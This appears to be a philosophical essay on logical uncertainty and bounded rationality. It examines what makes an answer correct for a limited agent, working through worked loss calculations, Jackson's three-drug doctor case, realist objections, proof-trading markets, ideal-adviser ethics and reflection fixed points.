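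Some work in decision theory deliberately studies the ideal first. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, a set of slides on proof-based agents, Slepnev asks what the "correct" decision is if the effort of reasoning doesn't matter, and which way of deciding we are trying to approximate. Slepnev is not trying to model people or build efficient programs.

*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* uses a weaker ideal, a reasoner with a limited pool of theorems. It counts this reasoner's beliefs as correct for a limited agent that has proved the same theorems, so once the robot has ruled out six digits, its correct credence that the digit is 3 is 1/4. If "correct" means what the robot would believe after enough reflection, the correct credence is 1.

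### Four standards for an answer

An answer can count as correct because it is true, because it is best by the agent's present credences, because the best available program would give it, or because the agent would endorse it on reflection. The table applies these four standards to two earlier examples.

| Standard | Taking 0.6 when the digit of pi is 1 | Answering "7" for the trillionth prime |
|---|---|---|
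| Truth | Wrong, since the digit pays more | Wrong |
| Present credences | Correct | Correct, along with "1", "3" and "9" |
| Best available program | Correct over many unpredictable digits | Correct over many large primes, but wrong for this prime alone |
| Reflection | Wrong about the digit, but reasonable given the deadline | Wrong about the prime, but reasonable given the deadline |

Judging an answer by the agent's present credences is the most lenient standard. An agent with a credence of 0.9 that the trillionth prime ends in 4 would pass if it answered "4", even though a moment's thought about divisibility would show that no prime ends in 4. That answer would count as a fault under bounded optimality, which judges a program by its results over a class of questions.

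Reflection gives two verdicts because the agent can reflect on two questions. One is what the digit is, and the other is what someone should answer if they have to choose before finding out. A robot that has finished counting will answer "3" to the first and "any of the four" to the second.

### When the most probable answer is a poor one

The robot should give the answer most likely to be correct, because a near miss earns no part of a cookie. When some errors are worse than others, an agent can do better by giving a different answer.

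Suppose an unfinished calculation leaves an agent with a credence of 0.4 that a certain number is 10, 0.3 that it is 20 and 0.3 that it is 22. The agent's loss is the square of its error. If it answers 10, its average loss is

0.4 × 0² + 0.3 × 10² + 0.3 × 12² = 73.2

If it answers 17, its average loss is

0.4 × 7² + 0.3 × 3² + 0.3 × 5² = 29.8

The agent is certain that the number isn't 17, but 17 is a much better answer than 10. In general, the average loss from an answer a is

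29.64 + (a − 16.6)²

The average of the three candidates, weighted by their credences, is 16.6, which has the lowest expected loss of any answer. The best whole-number answer is 17.

| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average size of the error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 73.2 |
| 17 | 0 | 5.2 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 41.2 |
| 22 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 58.8 |

If only an exact answer gets any credit, the agent should say 10. If the loss is the size of the error, it should say 20, and if the loss is the square of the error, 17 is the best of the four. The agent's credences are the same in all three cases, so the best answer also depends on how bad each error is.

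An agent that answers "17" under these rules is making a choice, not claiming that the number is 17. Someone who didn't know about the squared loss could easily mistake the answer for such a claim. To inform this person, the agent could list the three candidates and its credences instead.

### The doctor and the three drugs

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) gives a well-known example of the same kind. The paper defends the view that people should act on the probable results of their actions. It uses this view to explain why a good person may focus on a small circle of people, since people can usually predict better how their actions will affect those they know well.

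Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* quotes an example in which a doctor, Jill, has to treat John's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill John, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

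Let relief have a utility of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and treat the relief as certain. With a credence of 1/2 that B is the cure, prescribing B has an expected utility of

1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × (−1,000) = −450

The same goes for C, but A is worth 90. Jill has credence 0 that A is the best drug and 1/2 that each of the others is, so ranking the drugs by their chance of being best would put A, the right prescription, last. With these utilities, she should prescribe B only if her credence that it is the cure exceeds about 0.99.

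Philosophers disagree about what Jill ought to do, in the strict sense of "ought". For an objectivist, the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best, so she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. For a prospectivist, it is the act with the best prospects given her evidence, so she ought to prescribe A. For a subjectivist, it depends on what the agent herself believes. Mason mentions that H. A. Prichard argued for subjectivism in 1932 and later convinced W. D. Ross, who defended it in 1939.

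Objectivism fits the way people ask for advice. If Jill asks a colleague what she ought to do, and the colleague knows that B is the cure, the helpful reply is "prescribe B", even though A is the best choice on Jill's evidence. But if Jill has nobody to ask, objectivism implies that she knowingly does the wrong thing by prescribing A, as any conscientious doctor would. A common compromise is to accept two senses of "ought", one for the best outcome and one for the best decision on the evidence.

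The philosopher Fred Feldman uses the same example to examine a defence of utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best total consequences. Critics object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an action, and some utilitarians reply that people need only maximise expected utility. Feldman argues that this reply doesn't convincingly answer the objection.

His doubt applies especially to an agent with a deadline, because expected utilities also take time to calculate and the agent may not finish. In the squared-error example, an agent that knew all three credences could still run out of time before finding the average of 16.6. Which answer is best by its present credences may then be another fact that follows from what the agent knows but that it hasn't worked out.

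Jackson's example can also become a case of logical uncertainty. Suppose the results of a drug trial are on Jill's desk and show that B is the cure, but analyzing them would take a week and John needs treatment today. After that week, Jill would say that B was the best drug. She should still prescribe A today, even though she is certain that she would not rank A first after the analysis. So she shouldn't simply guess which drug her future self would choose.

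She can instead ask what a doctor should do before completing the analysis, and after a week of thought she would still answer A. So an agent that uses reflection to guide its actions has to consider how it would, on reflection, judge a choice made with its present limits.

### The realist objection

A realist about arithmetic holds that a calculation has a correct answer regardless of what anyone would conclude about it. The product of 181 and 457 was 82,717 before anyone multiplied them. Careful reflection leads to 82,717 because that is the product, so the result of reflection is evidence of the correct answer. Defining "correct" as the result of reflection gets the explanation backwards.

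The difference matters, for example, when an agent believes that 7 × 8 is 54. To calculate 181 × 457, it multiplies 181 by 7, 50 and 400, adds the results and gets 82,697, which is 20 too low. It gets the same answer if it repeats the calculation, so the wrong answer is stable on this kind of reflection.

A defender of the definition can reply that the agent hasn't reflected enough, since it could add seven eights and get 56. The realist will then ask why adding the eights counts as reflection while learning to accept 54 everywhere else would not. If the reason is that the addition corrects an error, the definition is circular, because it uses the idea of a correct answer to explain which kinds of reflection count.

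The defender could avoid the circle by listing the rules of arithmetic and defining enough reflection as following them without error, since this definition mentions no particular answer. But the rules then determine the product whether or not any agent would ever follow them properly, so the defender has conceded to the realist nearly everything the objection claimed about sums.

Disagreement causes a similar problem. If one agent's reflection ended at 82,717 and another's at 82,697, the definition would seem to make each answer correct for the agent that reached it. Nobody would accept this if the number were the total on a bill they had to pay. The realist can simply say that one of the agents made a mistake.

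The objection seems to succeed for arithmetic, since reflection doesn't make an answer to a sum correct. But that isn't a reason for an agent to stop using reflection as a guide, because an agent with sound methods is more likely to be right after checking its work.

### Where the two views agree and where they part

The two views agree on the answer to any question that a proof can settle, and differ only on what makes that answer correct. An agent that goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach one that settles the question. If its axioms and rules are sound, what it proves is also true. On both views, the last digit of the trillionth prime is 3, and the agent has the same reason to finish the count if it has time.

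The realist view and the view that "correct" means "what reflection would conclude" give different answers when no check exists, as with a program that runs for ever although no proof shows it. The realist still counts "it runs for ever" as correct. On the other view, if reflection only accepts what it can prove, neither "it stops" nor "it runs for ever" is correct.

A trading game described in *Should prices sum to $1 for undecidable sentences?* (DaemonicSigil, 2026) can illustrate this difference. Players trade tickets that carry mathematical sentences, and anyone who can prove the sentence on a ticket can redeem it for $1. A ticket's price therefore reflects how likely people think it is that someone will find a proof. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence S. Then nobody can directly redeem a ticket on S or on "not S", so both may look worthless.

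But the game also lets a player exchange a ticket on A and a ticket on B for one on "A and B" and one on "A or B". This is fair because the two pairs always contain the same number of true sentences. A player who holds tickets on S and "not S" can therefore exchange them for one on "S and not S" and one on "S or not S". The first is worthless, but the second pays $1 because "S or not S" is immediately provable in ordinary logic. The original tickets must therefore be worth $1 together, even though nobody can ever find out whether S is true.

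In constructive logic, a proof of "S or not S" must contain a proof of S or a proof of "not S", so the player couldn't collect the $1 without one of those proofs. DaemonicSigil notes that automatic proof checkers are constructive by nature, although their users can add "S or not S" as an axiom. The price of the pair thus depends on whether one accepts that every sentence is true or false, even without a proof.

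### Questions of value

Usually, no computation or experiment would settle an ethical disagreement to everyone's satisfaction. Someone who has learned all the ordinary facts may still be unsure whether a painful truth is better than a comforting lie. A moral realist will say that the question still has an answer, as an arithmetic problem does. For those who doubt this, reflection may be the only thing that could make one answer better than another.

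*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* asks what people can be uncertain about if moral realism is false. One answer is their "idealized values", or what they would value if they were "perfectly wise and informed". One can make this definite by describing a suitable procedure for moral reflection and asking where it would lead. A change of mind after a good argument could then be an insight rather than just a change of taste.

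Ideal-adviser theories develop this idea. In an example by the philosopher Peter Railton, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed version of Lonnie, considering his situation, would want him to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie depends on what this adviser would want him to want.

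Michael Smith proposes a similar account of reasons for action, in which people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. In a case he discusses, a squash player has just lost and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But in his present mood he would hit his opponent if he got that close, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave. Like Jill after her week of analysis, the adviser has to allow for the limits of the person who will act.

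Smith also holds that moral claims presuppose that fully rational people would come to agree. If they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes. If someone who valued only cruelty could reflect forever without making a mistake and still keep those values, a theory that doesn't require agreement might count cruelty as good for that person to pursue. Smith would have to show that the person was not fully rational.

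David Sobel doubts that one adviser could have all the information required. To compare two lives, the adviser needs to know what each is like to live, and a list of facts may not convey that. Some experiences also exclude others. For example, a person who has known only one way of life experiences it differently from a person who has tried every alternative. The adviser could live through the lives one by one, forgetting each before starting the next, but it is unclear how the adviser would then compare them. Sobel also suggests that the adviser might see an ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and so value it very little.

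Connie Rosati objects that so much information could change a person's character. The adviser might have a different temperament and care about different things, so the original person could reasonably ask why the adviser's wishes should have any authority. Those wishes may also depend on the order of the experiences and on the traits the person had at the start.

These objections matter much less for a sum. An adviser with a completely different personality would still get 82,717, and the original person could check it. When an answer can't be checked, the adviser's authority has to come from its relation to the person it advises. The case for defining "correct" by reflection is therefore strongest in ethics, but it is also least clear there which process of reflection should count.

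Decision theory may be in a similar position. In the bet on the millionth digit of pi, no calculation shows whether an agent that has found an even digit should still pay the $100. Theorists often turn to reflective equilibrium, a method of correcting principles and judgements about cases against each other until they agree. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* accepts that the method suits a handful of applications, but argues that appeals to it won't achieve what most philosophers expect.

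*how to not do decision theory backwards* makes a related objection. It argues against choosing a decision theory because it fits one's intuitions about particular decision problems, even if those intuitions are strong and come from deep reflection and an attempt to correct for every bias. An example is taking it as an axiom that a good theory recommends cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. If the post is right, the fact that a theorist still holds a verdict after long reflection is weak evidence for that verdict in this field, because the theorist may only be confirming the intuition they started with.

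### Whether an agent can use a verdict it cannot compute

An obvious objection to defining the "correct" answer as the one an agent would reach on reflection is that the definition is useless. If the agent could compute that answer, it would give it, and if it can't, being told that the answer is correct doesn't help.

But an agent can have a credence about what it would conclude after a year of thought, just as it can about a remote digit of pi, because both are unknown outputs of a computation.

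*Whose expected value?* turns this into a principle called Ideal Reflection. Our expected values should match our expectations of what an ideal agent's expected values would be:

EV(a) = Σ p_i × V_i(a)

Here V_i(a) is one value the ideal agent might assign to option a, and p_i is our credence that it would assign this value. Because people often can't give numbers, the principle in the post requires only comparisons, such as expecting the ideal agent to rank one intervention above another. Someone might find a charity's plan very appealing but be unsure what the ideal agent would think of it after considering everything.

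This principle handles Jill's case correctly. Her ideal self would value A at 90 and B at either 100 or −1,000. Jill averages these to get 90 for A and −450 for B, so she prescribes A. If she instead tried to copy her ideal self's most probable choice, she would prescribe B or C and have an even chance of killing John.

Ideal Reflection doesn't help the robot, because its credence that it would answer "3" after ideal reflection is just its credence that the digit is 3. The principle is useful when an agent has evidence about how reflection tends to turn out. Suppose an agent gave a credence of 0.8 to each of 100 proof sketches and later found that only 60 were sound. It should expect a similar sketch to have about a 0.6 probability of surviving checking. If it gains 1 for asserting a sound result and loses 3 for asserting an unsound one, the expected value of asserting is −0.6, compared with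 +0.2 at a credence of 0.8. The agent therefore shouldn't assert the result, even though it hasn't found any fault in the new sketch.

People seem to have this kind of uncertainty about their own choices. Enke and Graeber, in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, define cognitive uncertainty as people's uncertainty about which decision is best given their preferences. It may arise, for example, because they don't know their preferences or how to combine the parts of a problem. Cognitive uncertainty is associated with some well-known behavioural anomalies, which Enke and Graeber suggest may reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences.

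An estimate can also improve gradually as the agent thinks. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with a quantity made up of twenty parts. Each part counts as 4.5 until an argument supplies its actual value. If the first two turn out to be 5 and 4, the estimate is

5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90

Once the agent has considered all twenty arguments, its estimate should equal the correct answer, but it has a usable number at every stage.

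An agent that estimates what an ideal agent would believe should not also copy its certainty. The ideal agent is certain of the trillionth prime's last digit. If the robot also became certain of one of the four possible digits, it would be wrong in about three cases out of four. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues more generally that an ideal agent's credences don't show what ours should be, because we face different difficulties. Even if an unboundedly rational agent should have exact credences, that gives a limited agent no reason to invent exact ones.

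Philosophers disagree about how far an unreachable ideal can set a standard. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the standard model of choice, read as a norm, as an ideal to which real agents should "perhaps aspire". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists reject complete consistency as a standard for human beliefs because no human could check all their beliefs for consistency. They may appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". But an ideal can be useful for measuring errors even if nobody has a duty to reach it. For example, the last digit of the trillionth prime is the obvious standard for scoring the robot's guess, though the robot does nothing wrong by not knowing it.

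Even with the reply to the charge of uselessness, defining "correct" as what the agent would say after enough reflection can't explain why 1/4 is a better credence than 1/10 for a robot that has only ten seconds. Under that definition, the correct estimate of the answer the robot would reach after enough reflection is that answer itself. Explaining why 1/4 is better requires a standard tied to the agent's limits, such as the fixed pool of theorems in *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, or the agent's record over many similar questions.

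### How much reflection is enough

An agent has thought long enough about a sum once it has completed the calculation and checked it. But when a question isn't guaranteed to have a proof, the agent can't always wait for one. transhumanist_atom_understander's *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* discusses programs that cooperate with another program if they can prove that they should, and otherwise defect. To run such a program as a search, its designer has to set a maximum proof length, beyond which the program stops searching. A proof might lie just beyond this limit, so the limit can determine whether the program cooperates.

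The post proposes searching for proofs of both answers at once and stopping at the first one found. This removes the limit, but the program may run forever without answering. In *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (2026), the same writer adds that if the axioms are inconsistent, the answer depends on the order of the search. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including both "I should cooperate" and "I should defect", and the program acts on whichever of the two it proves first.

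Under another definition, an agent has reflected enough once its answer has stopped changing for good. Suppose an agent watches a program and says "it runs for ever" until it sees the program stop. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every program, even when no proof exists. But while the program is still running, the agent doesn't know whether its current answer is final. For the harder question of whether a program stops on every possible input, no computable rule eventually settles on the right answer for all programs.

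This definition also depends on the agent's default answer. An agent that says "it stops" until someone proves otherwise will give that answer forever for some programs that never stop. An agent that says "it never stops" until it sees the program stop will also settle on an answer for these programs, and its answer will be right. Stability alone doesn't explain this difference, but the realist can explain it by what the program does.

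The order in which an agent reasons can matter even when its reasoning is sound and its final answer doesn't depend on that order. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* gives an example with three statements, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. The agent proves the relations between the statements one at a time, again dividing its credence equally among the combinations of truth values it hasn't ruled out.

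| What the agent has proved so far | Credence in A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| At least one statement is true | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 1/3 |

If the agent has to choose before the last step, it will choose B or C, because it gives each a credence of 1/2. Nothing about the problem favours them over A. If the agent had started with the facts about B instead, it would have given B a credence of 1/4 and A a credence of 1/2. Once it has proved all the facts, it gives each statement 1/3 in either case, so the order affects its choice only if it has to stop early.

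In other cases, more reflection never removes the effect of the starting point. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a person who has a couple of days to answer each question and can consult a function J that answers other questions. Call the person's answers R[J]. If J gives the same answers as R[J], further reflection leaves them unchanged, and J represents the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one such J exists, provided J can randomize its answers.

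The theorem doesn't guarantee that there is only one. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question, the person just asks J three times and takes the majority answer. If J says "yes" with probability p each time, independently, the person says "yes" with probability

3p² − 2p³

This equals p when p is 0, 1/2 or 1, so always saying "no", tossing a fair coin and always saying "yes" are all stable. If J starts at 0.6, one round of reflection raises the probability of "yes" to about 0.65, and further rounds push it towards 1. If J starts at 0.4, the probability falls to about 0.35 and then towards 0. A small difference at the start can therefore make two people with the same method of reflection permanently confident of opposite answers.

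On a mathematical question, the agent can do something other than ask J again, such as work through a proof, but on a question of value it may have nothing else to consult. Anyone who then defines the correct answer as the result of "enough reflection" must also specify the starting point, method and order of that reflection, and different people could reasonably choose these differently.
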